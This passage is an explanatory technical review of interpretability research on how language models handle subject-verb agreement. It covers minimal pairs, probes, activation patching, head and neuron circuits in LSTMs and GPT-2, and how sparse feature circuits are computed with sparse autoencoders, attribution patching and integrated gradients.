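# Sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in transformer language models

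## Subject-verb agreement and how a model's internals are tested

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes the form matching its subject, as in "the key is" but "the keys are". In many languages the verb matches the subject's person as well as its number. English has kept little of this. Apart from "to be", an English verb changes to match its subject only in the present tense, where the third person singular takes an -s ("she walks", "they walk").

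A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Nobody programs the agreement rule into it, so whatever it does with "is" and "are" comes from its training text. For about a decade, researchers have used subject-verb agreement to study how these models work inside. They usually explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, a small set of the model's components and their connections that produces it. In a sparse feature circuit, the components are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity learned by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder.

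Agreement is well suited to testing a model's internals because the rule is short and nearly every test item has one right answer, yet a model can't reliably find that answer by looking only at the neighbouring word. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" and not with "cabinet", the singular noun right beside it. Any number of words can come between subject and verb, so no table of short word sequences can hold the rule, and a model has to work out, or at least approximate, which noun is the subject. Ordinary text rarely tests this ability. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on just the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still got the number of the verb wrong only 4.2% of the time. Researchers in this field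 therefore rely heavily on constructed sentences.

### Four constructions and a misleading noun

Most of the experiments on agreement circuits use a handful of sentence frames. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, work with four:

| Construction | Text given to the model | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
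| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |

The last two rows begin with the same words but need different verbs. When agreement is across the clause, the model must match the verb to "athlete" even though "managers" and "like" come between them. When it is within the clause, the verb agrees with "managers", the word just before it, and the potentially misleading noun, "athlete", comes earlier.

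Several papers on subject-verb agreement share test sentences or the templates behind them. Marks and colleagues adapted their data from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which extended templates from an earlier study of recurrent networks. *RelP* (2025), a paper on finding circuits with less computation, reuses example inputs from Marks and colleagues. A quirk of these templates could therefore affect the results of several papers.

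A noun between subject and verb is a distractor. If its number differs from the subject's, the verb can wrongly agree with it, as in "the keys to the cabinet is". This error is called agreement attraction, and many papers call such a distractor an attractor. People make the same mistake, though less often than the early neural models did. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) asked a recurrent network and online volunteers to choose between sentences such as "The author that the minister likes laughs" and the same sentence with "laugh". With both nouns singular, the network was right 83% of the time and the volunteers 96%. With a plural subject and a singular distractor ("The authors that the minister likes laugh"), the network fell to 18% and the volunteers to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so at 18% the network was systematically choosing the wrong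 verb. Attraction doesn't explain all of these errors, because the network was right only 50% of the time when both nouns were plural, which suggests a general bias towards singular verbs.

Distance alone seems to matter much less. Finlayson and colleagues found that in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer language model, one or two adverbs between subject and verb ("The father openly and deliberately avoids") had little effect on the margin in favour of the right form, while a prepositional phrase of about the same length reduced it. Attraction still appears in newer work. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. Accuracy on those nouns declined as the number of distractors rose from none to three.

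### Putting a number on the preference

The usual unit of measurement is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. (Marvin and Linzen's pairs differ in the verb. In work on circuits they nearly always differ in the number of the subject.) Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". For each input they take the difference in log probability between the two verb forms:

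$$G = \log p(\text{is} \mid \text{text}) - \log p(\text{are} \mid \text{text})$$

A model that handles the pair correctly has a positive G on "The key to the cabinet" and a negative G on "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B, a mid-sized member of a family of open research models, averages 3.48 in favour of the right form on sentences of this type. G is logarithmic, so this means the right form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Yao and colleagues also report accuracy, counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. This is sensible, because a model that always answers "is" would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs. Pythia-1B gets 94.8% of pairs right, and its errors involve distractors of the opposite number.

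Log probabilities are harder to read than plain probabilities, but they measure a component's contribution more consistently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that each component of a transformer adds something to the raw score of each word. The difference in log probability between two words is exactly the difference between their raw scores, so the same contribution counts for roughly the same amount wherever it occurs. Adding 2 to one word's score, however, might raise its probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the scores beforehand. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when one word's score overtakes the other's.

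Whatever scale is used, the measure has a weakness, which is that researchers must choose the verbs to test. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) found that tests on hand-picked pairs overestimate how systematically a model conjugates arbitrary verbs, and that models score up to 40% better on verbs they rate as likely in the context. Marvin and Linzen had seen the same effect on a small scale, when their recurrent network was right every time with "is" and "are" in simple sentences but only 60% of the time with "swims". So a circuit that explains how a model chooses between "is" and "are" may not explain how it chooses between "swim" and "swims".

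### "The keys to the cabinet" inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are often whole words but can be parts of words. One Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Researchers studying agreement often choose nouns and verbs that are single tokens, so that the singular and plural sentences line up position by position. The example here has five positions, which Yao and colleagues number from zero: The₀ keys₁ to₂ the₃ cabinet₄.

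The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes all five vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the existing vectors. The running total at a position is called the residual stream at that position. In Pythia-1B, each vector has 2,048 entries and there are 16 layers.

Attention heads and MLP neurons add to the vector at each position. Attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "cabinet" can take in information from "keys" but not the reverse. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons are the hidden units of each layer's feed-forward block. Each neuron works on one position at a time. It activates to the degree that the vector there matches a certain pattern, then adds its own fixed direction, scaled by its activation. Pythia-1B has 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons in every layer, for a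 total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The choice between "is" and "are" therefore depends on the vector at "cabinet". This is difficult because that vector started out as the representation of a singular noun, and the plural noun that determines the verb is three positions back.

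Yao and colleagues divide the task into three steps that any mechanism for agreement must perform: registering the subject's number, moving that information to the last position, and favouring the matching verb form there. Only attention heads can move the information, because no other part of the model carries information between positions. The architecture doesn't determine whether the number moves from "keys" to "cabinet" directly or by way of "to" or "the". It also leaves open whether one neuron or thousands register a plural, and whether the final preference for "are" comes from the head that brought the information or from neurons in later layers.

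### Present is not the same as used

One way to look for the subject's number is to train a probe, which is a simple classifier. The experimenter collects activations (the values inside the model as it runs) for many sentences, labels them by whether the subject is singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the subject's number.

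In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied probes to BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. In every layer, a linear probe could extract nearly all the information about number from the vectors at both nouns and verbs. But the vector at "keys" in the last layer has no further influence on any other position, so even a perfect reading there is not evidence of how the model picks the verb. Information must be extractable for the model to use it, but a probe can also find an encoding that the model does not rely on, which Lasri and colleagues call spurious.

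They tested what BERT relied on by erasing the directions their probes had found, and agreement got worse. They also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and that most of the information reaches the verb's position through other tokens. BERT sees text on both sides of the verb, so models that run left to right may not route the information this way, but the finding is a reason not to assume that it passes directly from subject to verb.

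### Activation patching on one pair

Activation patching goes straight to the intervention. It replaces a component's activation with the value the same component had on another input, and measures what happens to the output. Take one attention head at the position of "cabinet", with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and note the log probability of "is" minus that of "are". Say it is +3.
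2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", where the same difference is −3, and save the head's output at "cabinet".
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the saved one and let every later layer carry on from there.
4. Read off the difference again. If it is now −1, the patch has moved it by 4 out of a possible 6.

Marks and colleagues write the effect of the patch as

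$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here m is the log probability difference, a is the component, x_clean is the input that the model is running on, and a_patch is the component's value saved from the other input. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the experimenter sets the component's value directly. IE stands for indirect effect, the part of the input change's effect on the output that passes through this component. In the example, IE is −4.

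The first and third runs used the same model and text. The experimenter changed only one head's output, so that change caused the shift in the verb. A probe doesn't provide this comparison because it leaves the model's output unchanged.

The choice of sentence pair also determines which components patching can find. Both sentences contain "cabinet", call for a verb next, and are in English, so patching will miss components that handle only these shared properties. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that lead the model to predict a country's name.

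A patch that damages the model also shrinks the gap between "is" and "are", because a damaged model tends to give all words similar probabilities. A fall from +3 to 0 could therefore be damage, but a fall to −1 is harder to explain that way, since the model now favours the other verb. A large effect in a late layer does not show that the information about the subject's grammatical number originated there. The output of a late component depends on the components before it, so patching it also carries over their effects.

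A related technique, mean ablation, replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. If the dataset contains as many singular subjects as plural ones, this removes the component's information about whether the current subject is singular or plural, but roughly preserves what the component does on every sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly better justified than setting the activation to zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. They still prefer patching from a matched input where one exists, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to states that occur in normal use.

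Yao and colleagues use both techniques. They call a component necessary to the degree that mean ablation removes the preference for the right verb, and sufficient to the degree that swapping its activation between the two members of a pair shifts the preference to the other verb. A component can score high on sufficiency but low on necessity. For example, if two heads each carry the subject's number and either is enough, ablating one changes little and makes it look dispensable. Researchers have found similar redundancy in real models, where backup heads take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Effects measured one component at a time can therefore understate what a component normally does. Faithfulness and completeness, the scores for a whole circuit, also rely on ablation, but of many components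 at once.

### From behaviour to single units: the recurrent networks

The modern line of work starts with Linzen and colleagues in 2016, who used an LSTM rather than a transformer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a fixed number of internal values, with gates that control what it stores and discards. When trained specifically to predict the number of the coming verb, their LSTM erred on 0.83% of cases overall and on 17.6% of those with four distractors of the opposite number. When trained as an ordinary language model, it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Even a far larger model from Google erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single such distractor, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network the rule. About sixteen months later, *Colorless green recurrent networks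 dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) contradicted that conclusion. Its more carefully tuned LSTM language models reached 81% on long-distance agreement in English and 92% in Italian, the latter close to human accuracy. When the content words were replaced with random ones, so that meaning could not help, the scores fell only to 74% and 86%.

Researchers then began to study the models' internals. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to locate where an LSTM's record of the subject's number became corrupted, then adjusted the network's states to correct it, which sharply raised accuracy on difficult sentences. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took the English model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has 1,300 hidden units, and set each unit to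 zero in turn. Zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor, such as "The boys near the car greet", from 92% to 48%. Zeroing unit 988 reduced accuracy on the reverse case from 87% to 54%. Each unit mattered only for subjects of that number, and neither made much difference when subject and verb were adjacent.

Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the two units protected the stored number from the distractor. Another unit, 1150, became active at the subject, stayed active until the verb and then dropped off sharply. Its exceptionally strong connections to the number units held the stored value in place and blocked new input while unit 1150 was active. The network also had ten short-range units that tracked the number of the most recent noun. The long-range units almost always had the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb,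 so Lakretz and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that interference from the short-range units caused attraction errors.

None of this applies directly to a transformer, which has no memory cell to hold a value from word to word. The information that "keys" is plural stays at the position of "keys" until an attention head copies it to a later position.

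## Agreement neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

In 2021, well before researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models, Finlayson and colleagues searched GPT-2 and two other transformers for single units that encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, as Lakretz and colleagues had done with an LSTM. Their findings about neurons are now mostly of historical interest, but Marks and colleagues adapted the study's sentences for the first tests of feature circuits.

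Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, from DistilGPT-2 with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48, plus Transformer-XL and XLNet. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six constructions. Four are the simple, prepositional and relative-clause frames that Marks and colleagues later used. The other two put one or two adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire".

### Swapping the subject, one neuron at a time

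For each prompt, Finlayson and colleagues computed the ratio

$$y = \frac{p(\text{wrong form})}{p(\text{right form})}$$

and then changed the number of the subject while keeping the original labels for "right" and "wrong". Suppose a model finds "is" 32 times as probable as "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" 32 times as probable as "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Then y is 1/32 on the first prompt and 32 after the swap. The total effect is the second value divided by the first, minus one, which comes to 1,023. When subject and verb were adjacent, the average total effect in GPT-2 ran from about 1,000 to 5,000. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

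To measure one neuron's part in this, they patched in its value from the swapped prompt. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the resulting relative change in the ratio:

$$\text{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{z\,\leftarrow\,\text{swapped}}}{y} - 1\right]$$

This is activation patching with a ratio in place of a log difference. The scale can mislead because independent effects multiply. A neuron that doubles the odds of the wrong form has an NIE of only 1, but ten such neurons, if they acted independently, would raise the odds 1,024-fold and account for the whole total effect of 1,023.

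Finlayson and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an entry in the model's vectors, so they count 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Small. The MLP neurons in later circuit studies are different units, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer.

### One mechanism or two?

For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the NIEs of the top 5% of neurons. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effect rose towards the top of the network. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. In GPT-2 models with random weights the effects were tiny, so the patterns come from training. In larger models, the effect was spread over more layers and had lower peaks.

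Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of them active only when subject and verb are adjacent. But a single mechanism could produce both layer-by-layer effect curves, which look as expected if the patches were applied at the subject's position. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb from that position, so late layers there can still affect the prediction. In "The mother behind the cars approves", the model predicts the verb from "cars", which nothing added by the last layer at "mother" can reach, so patching that layer at "mother" must have zero effect.

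XLNet would fit this account too. It predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so it never produces the verb at the subject's position, and XLNet's effects fell to zero in every construction. Finlayson and colleagues read the same result as a sign that XLNet has one unified mechanism, which they suggested came from its training on shuffled word orders.

They also found that GPT-2 Medium favoured the correct verb form more strongly for plural subjects than for singular ones in every construction. Marvin and Linzen's recurrent network had shown the opposite pattern.

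### Which constructions share neurons

If two constructions rely on the same mechanism, the neurons that matter most for one should also matter for the other. Finlayson and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for every construction and counted how many each pair of constructions shared. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their neurons. They then compared the overlaps with a table of expected similarities based on linguistic properties, such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause.

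In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps in neurons between constructions resembled the expected similarities most closely in layer 21 of 24. Constructions that a linguist would group together tended to share neurons, although nobody had trained the model on syntactic labels. In a layer-by-layer analysis of DistilGPT-2, sharing generally increased up to the upper-middle layers and fell sharply in the last layer.

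This evidence suggests partly shared machinery, but it is weak. The main comparison uses the best-matching layer of each model. Finlayson and colleagues also gave distance more weight in their table after a first version made some constructions look more alike than they thought right. XLNet shared fewer neurons between constructions than the other models did, which is hard to reconcile with reading its curves as evidence of a unified mechanism. Marks and colleagues later compared constructions using SAE features.

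The researchers learned little from the attention heads. When they applied the same swap to the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out, and they wrote that the results might be noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results, in which head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10, counting from zero) always mattered. But that head always attended to the second word of the prompt. In these templates the second word is always a noun and usually the subject, so a head that tracks only position would look like one that finds subjects.

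At least one head must carry the subject's number whenever subject and verb are apart, so many heads probably share the task, and swapping any one of them has little effect. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies have largely not explored whether different constructions share individual heads.

### A circuit of twelve heads

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), a single-author project limited to 80 hours, studies the attention heads directly and uses much simpler text. The prompt is often just a name. The model should continue "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". Six variations, including negation, tense and pronouns, combine into 64 conditions with 100 prompts each.

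Africa found the circuit in three steps:

1. Replace each head's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt, for instance one with a plural subject, and record how far the gap between the two verb forms shifts.
2. Rank the heads by the size of that shift, and add them to the circuit from the top down, keeping those that improve its accuracy.
3. Test the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with one drawn at random from other prompts. Stop once accuracy is close to the full model's.

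Head 11.7 had the largest effect, and two more of the top four heads were also in the last layer. In the base condition, which used a singular name, the search ended with 12 of the 144 heads, spread over seven layers. This circuit was right 65% of the time and the full model 70%, so the circuit keeps 93% of the model's accuracy. It keeps 75% of the model's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

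For each harder condition, Africa started from those 12 heads and added more.

| Condition | Example | Right / wrong | Heads | Circuit accuracy | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alice | walks / walk | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural | Alice and Bob | walk / walks | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Pronoun | She | walks / walk | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Negation | Alice does not | walk / walks | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
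| Past tense | Alice | walked / walk | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Prefix | Surprisingly, Alice | walks / walked | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice | eats / eat | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | | | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The plural row is the most damaging, because even with 11 extra heads the circuit is barely better than chance on plural subjects. Africa used changes of number to rank the heads, but measured base accuracy only on singular subjects. The right answer in that condition always ends in -s, so a set of heads that merely favoured -s would do well without registering the subject's number. Scoring singular and plural prompts as pairs, as Yao and colleagues do, would have exposed the failure on plural subjects immediately.

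Several of the other rows hardly concern agreement. The prefix and past-tense examples depend on tense, and nothing in the bare prompt "Alice" indicates the past tense. After "does not", the verb takes its bare form whatever the subject, which may also be why the full model scores perfectly on the combined prompts. Africa attributes the 97 heads for irregular verbs to memorised word forms, but "eats" adds an -s just as "walks" does. No condition puts a distractor between subject and verb, so the circuit has not been tested on phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". A circuit of 125 heads includes 87% of the total, so it does little to narrow down which heads matter.

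Five heads recurred in every condition: 11.4, 11.6, 11.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Africa then sorted the base circuit into four groups by where the heads attend:

- Subject anchors attend strongly from the verb to the subject.
- Diffuse scanners (0.8 and 1.0) spread their attention over all the earlier words.
- A conjunction tracker (1.1) attends to "and".
- Invariant heads (0.4 and 6.0) mostly attend to the current word, or attend evenly, whatever the subject's number.

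Africa calls this grouping very loose and the analysis behind it inconclusive. The analysis uses grammatical and ungrammatical versions of two short sentences, "Alice walks" and "Alice and Bob walk". "Alice" is both the subject and the first word in each, and many of the later heads attend strongly to the first word. Africa accepts that these heads may only be attending to the first word or responding to a proper noun, with no connection to agreement. He is also sceptical of drawing conclusions from circuits that performed badly, because a greedy search can miss heads that help only in combination.

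Another gap is that Africa replaced only attention heads. Every MLP layer kept running during the tests, so the "12-head circuit" is really 12 heads plus all of GPT-2's MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had already shown that this could hide important parts of the circuit. It treated GPT-2 Small as a network of 32,491 connections between heads, MLP layers, the input and the output, and searched for the ones that matter on 2,000 agreement prompts with varied sentence structures. With good search methods, about 250 connections gave a circuit that behaved much like the full model. One connection, from the input words to the first MLP layer, was essential. A search method that used less compute missed it, and the circuits it found failed completely until they had 1,000 connections.

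### One unit, several jobs

A head that matters for agreement may be polysemantic, meaning that it also does other, unrelated things. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how common this is among the heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE on the combined output of all 12 heads in each layer. Each feature's direction divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each of the 144 heads, they took the ten features most closely tied to it and read the text on which those features were active.

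All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of heads seem to do at least two different jobs. This estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as related, and ten features per head is a small sample. Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head, 10.2, without the SAE. This head appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a text ("Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and to complete web addresses. They ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, using a separate dataset for each task, and removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both.

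Patching between minimal pairs measures only what an attention head contributes to agreement, so it misses the head's other functions. A researcher who labels the head an agreement head from this result has no basis for predicting what it does on other text. Ablation removes all of the head's functions at once, so some of the damage to verb prediction may come from losing functions other than agreement.

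Single neurons raise the same difficulty. If the model stores grammatical number as a direction across hundreds of vector entries, each entry holds a small part of it mixed with parts of much else, and ranking the top 5% of neurons will produce a long list with no obvious meaning. This was the main argument for replacing neurons and heads with learned features. It now looks less decisive because later work on Llama 3.1 8B found that neurons can form small circuits too.

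### Learned features in GPT-2

The evidence on how GPT-2 itself handles agreement is still limited to attention heads and neurons. The closest work to a feature-level study is an editing test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which changes the verb by editing SAE features but does not trace what determines those features or what they affect.

The way researchers pick important features has a fault. A few extremely large values dominate GPT-2's activations, so that at layer 6 about 97% of the variance lies along one direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct that direction from an arbitrary set of features, which differs between training runs. Removing any of these features badly damages the model, so they fill the top places in any ranking by importance.

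Delisle and Tan used agreement as the test case. They chose five features from the top 50 and set them to the values they take when the subject has the other grammatical number. An edit succeeded if it flipped the model's choice between "is" and "are", and if the choice didn't change when the values came from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed. No edit succeeded with the standard ranking. When they excluded the features tied to the dominant direction, 9% of edits succeeded, with a range of 3% to 18% across three SAEs. Editing a single feature worked almost as well as editing five. Doubling the size of the edit raised the success rate to 49%. In Gemma-2-2B, where one direction is less dominant, about 65% of edits succeeded without doubling, under either ranking.

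The low success rate in GPT-2 is weak evidence that the model lacks number features. The 50 candidates were the features that matter most for predicting Wikipedia text, and a good number feature might easily rank below them. The edits also left the SAE error in place, and that error may still carry the original subject's number. In a second version, Delisle and Tan edited the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, and chose features by how often they flipped the verb. The success rate rose to 34%, but because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from removing the error.

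## How a sparse feature circuit is computed and scored

Delisle and Tan edited a few SAE features at a time and checked whether the verb flipped, while Marks and colleagues consider all of a model's features at once. Their method estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice of verb, keeps the features with a large effect, works out which of them feed into which, and tests the resulting graph by ablating everything outside it. They released the paper in 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR in 2025, with changes to some formulas that matter for reproducing the circuits.

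### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a network with a single hidden layer. Researchers train a separate SAE for each place in the model they want to examine. Marks and colleagues trained 19 for Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model. One covers the embeddings, which are the tokens' initial vectors, and the other 18 cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each layer.

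At each of these places the activation is a vector x with 512 entries. The encoder turns it into 32,768 feature activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\right)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of the matrix W_E holds one feature's pattern, so f_i measures how far x matches pattern i beyond a learned cutoff, and is zero if x falls short of it. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

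$$\hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

Column i of W_D is the direction v_i that feature i contributes, and it always has length 1. The bias b_D is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that Marks and colleagues set to 0.1. With λ at zero, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, while a very large λ would leave nearly every feature off and the SAE would reconstruct almost nothing. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could halve its feature activations and double the length of its directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

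The slides for Marks and colleagues' ICLR talk use the mean squared error as the first term instead of the distance. The same λ weights the terms differently in the two formulas, so anyone retraining the SAEs would need to check the released code.

The training data are activations from about two billion tokens of general text, with no labels for grammatical number, subjects or anything else. A feature that is active on plural nouns was learned because it helped to reconstruct activations with few active features. Researchers name features afterwards by reading the text on which they are active. Many features stop activating during training, so every 25,000 steps Marks and colleagues reset those that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps.

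The experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a larger Google model with 26 layers, used ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features each and a slightly different activation function. The rest of the method is the same for both models.

### The part that the SAE misses

The reconstruction is never perfect. Whatever is left over is the SAE error, ε(x), which makes the following equation exact by definition:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

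In an invented two-dimensional example, the activation is x = (3.2, 3.9) and the bias is zero. One feature is active, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. It contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the error is (0.2, −0.1).

In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, between 54 and 108 of the 32,768 features are active on an average token, depending on the layer. Their reconstructions capture 85% to 96% of the variance, but the model is sensitive to what is missing. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer, the model's average loss per token rose by 0.24 to 0.58. At layer 2, the SAE captures 96% of the variance, yet the loss rises by 0.55, which means the typical probability of the actual next token falls by about 42%. Using the attention SAEs' reconstructions raises the loss by only 0.01 to 0.05, although these SAEs capture no more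 of the variance.

### Turning features and errors into nodes

Because the two sides of the equation are equal, an experimenter can replace x with the right-hand side while the model runs without changing the output. The feature activations and the error are then separate variables in the model's computation, and the experimenter can patch or ablate each one. Marks and colleagues treat each feature, and each SAE error, at each token position as a node of a graph.

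Because the graph includes the SAE errors, it computes exactly what the original model computes, and any agreement information the SAEs missed shows up as an error node with a measurable effect. A graph with only the features would keep the part that people can interpret, but it would describe a different model that predicts text noticeably worse, and it would omit the missed information. However, people can't interpret an error node, and it is a much larger unit than a feature node, holding 512 numbers instead of one.

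The method needs the gradient of the output with respect to each node, meaning how much the output changes per small change in the node's value. If the software computes the error in the obvious way, by subtracting the reconstruction from x, every feature will appear to have a gradient of zero. This is because raising feature i by 1 adds v_i to the reconstruction and subtracts v_i from the error, which leaves their sum unchanged.

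Marks and colleagues avoid this by making the software treat the error as a constant, a device known as a stop-gradient. This creates a second problem, because it also blocks most of the gradient on its way back to earlier layers. They therefore copy the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it. The chain rule offers a simpler route to the same node gradients, which they mention but don't use:

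$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i \qquad\qquad \nabla_{\epsilon}\, m = \nabla_x m$$

Here m is the quantity the experimenter measures at the output. A feature's gradient is the rate at which m changes as x moves along that feature's direction.

### A straight-line estimate of the indirect effect

Let g(a) be the value of m when the model runs on the clean sentence with one node forced to the value a. The indirect effect of patching that node is then

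$$\text{IE} = g(a_{\text{patch}}) - g(a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues define m as the log probability of the verb form that agrees with the patch sentence minus that of the form that agrees with the clean sentence. If the clean sentence is "The teacher" and the patch sentence is "The teachers", m is log p(are) − log p(is), and a node with a positive effect moves the model towards "are".

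An exact calculation takes one model run per node. In Pythia-70M, an average of about 1,900 features are active at each token position across all 19 SAEs, so 100 pairs of six-token sentences would take roughly a million runs. Larger models need far more.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing g with a straight line that has the same slope as g at the clean value. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

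$$g(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx g(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla g(a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Subtracting g(a_clean) from both sides gives the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

A feature's estimated effect is the change in its activation multiplied by the rate at which the metric m changes with that activation. If a plural-noun feature goes from 0 on "teacher" to 4 on "teachers", and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of the feature, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. For an SAE error, both factors are vectors, and the estimate is their dot product.

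This method is fast because it needs only three passes per sentence pair, however many nodes there are. One forward pass on each sentence gives the change in every node, and one backward pass on the clean sentence gives every gradient. Nanda calculated that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

He also noted that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. He recommended using the method for exploration, then checking the most promising components with ordinary activation patching. An SAE splits the residual stream into many small pieces, so the method should work better on features than on the vectors they come from.

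### Averaging the slope along the way

The first-order estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose m depends on a node as m(a) = max(0, a − 1), and the node goes from 0 on the clean sentence to 4 on the patch sentence. The function is flat up to 1 and then rises with slope 1, so the true effect is 3. But the slope at 0 is 0, so the first-order estimate is 0 × 4 = 0, and the node would be left out of the circuit despite its large effect. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* cites this underestimation at zero gradients as the reason for using a better approximation.

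Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had already met the problem when they tried to work out which pixels led a network to label an image as it did. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from the fact that the rise of a function between two points equals its average slope times the distance:

$$g(a_{\text{patch}}) - g(a_{\text{clean}}) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla g\big(\alpha\, a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{patch}}\big)\, d\alpha$$

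This is exact. The approximation comes from measuring the slope at a limited number of points. Marks and colleagues use N = 10:

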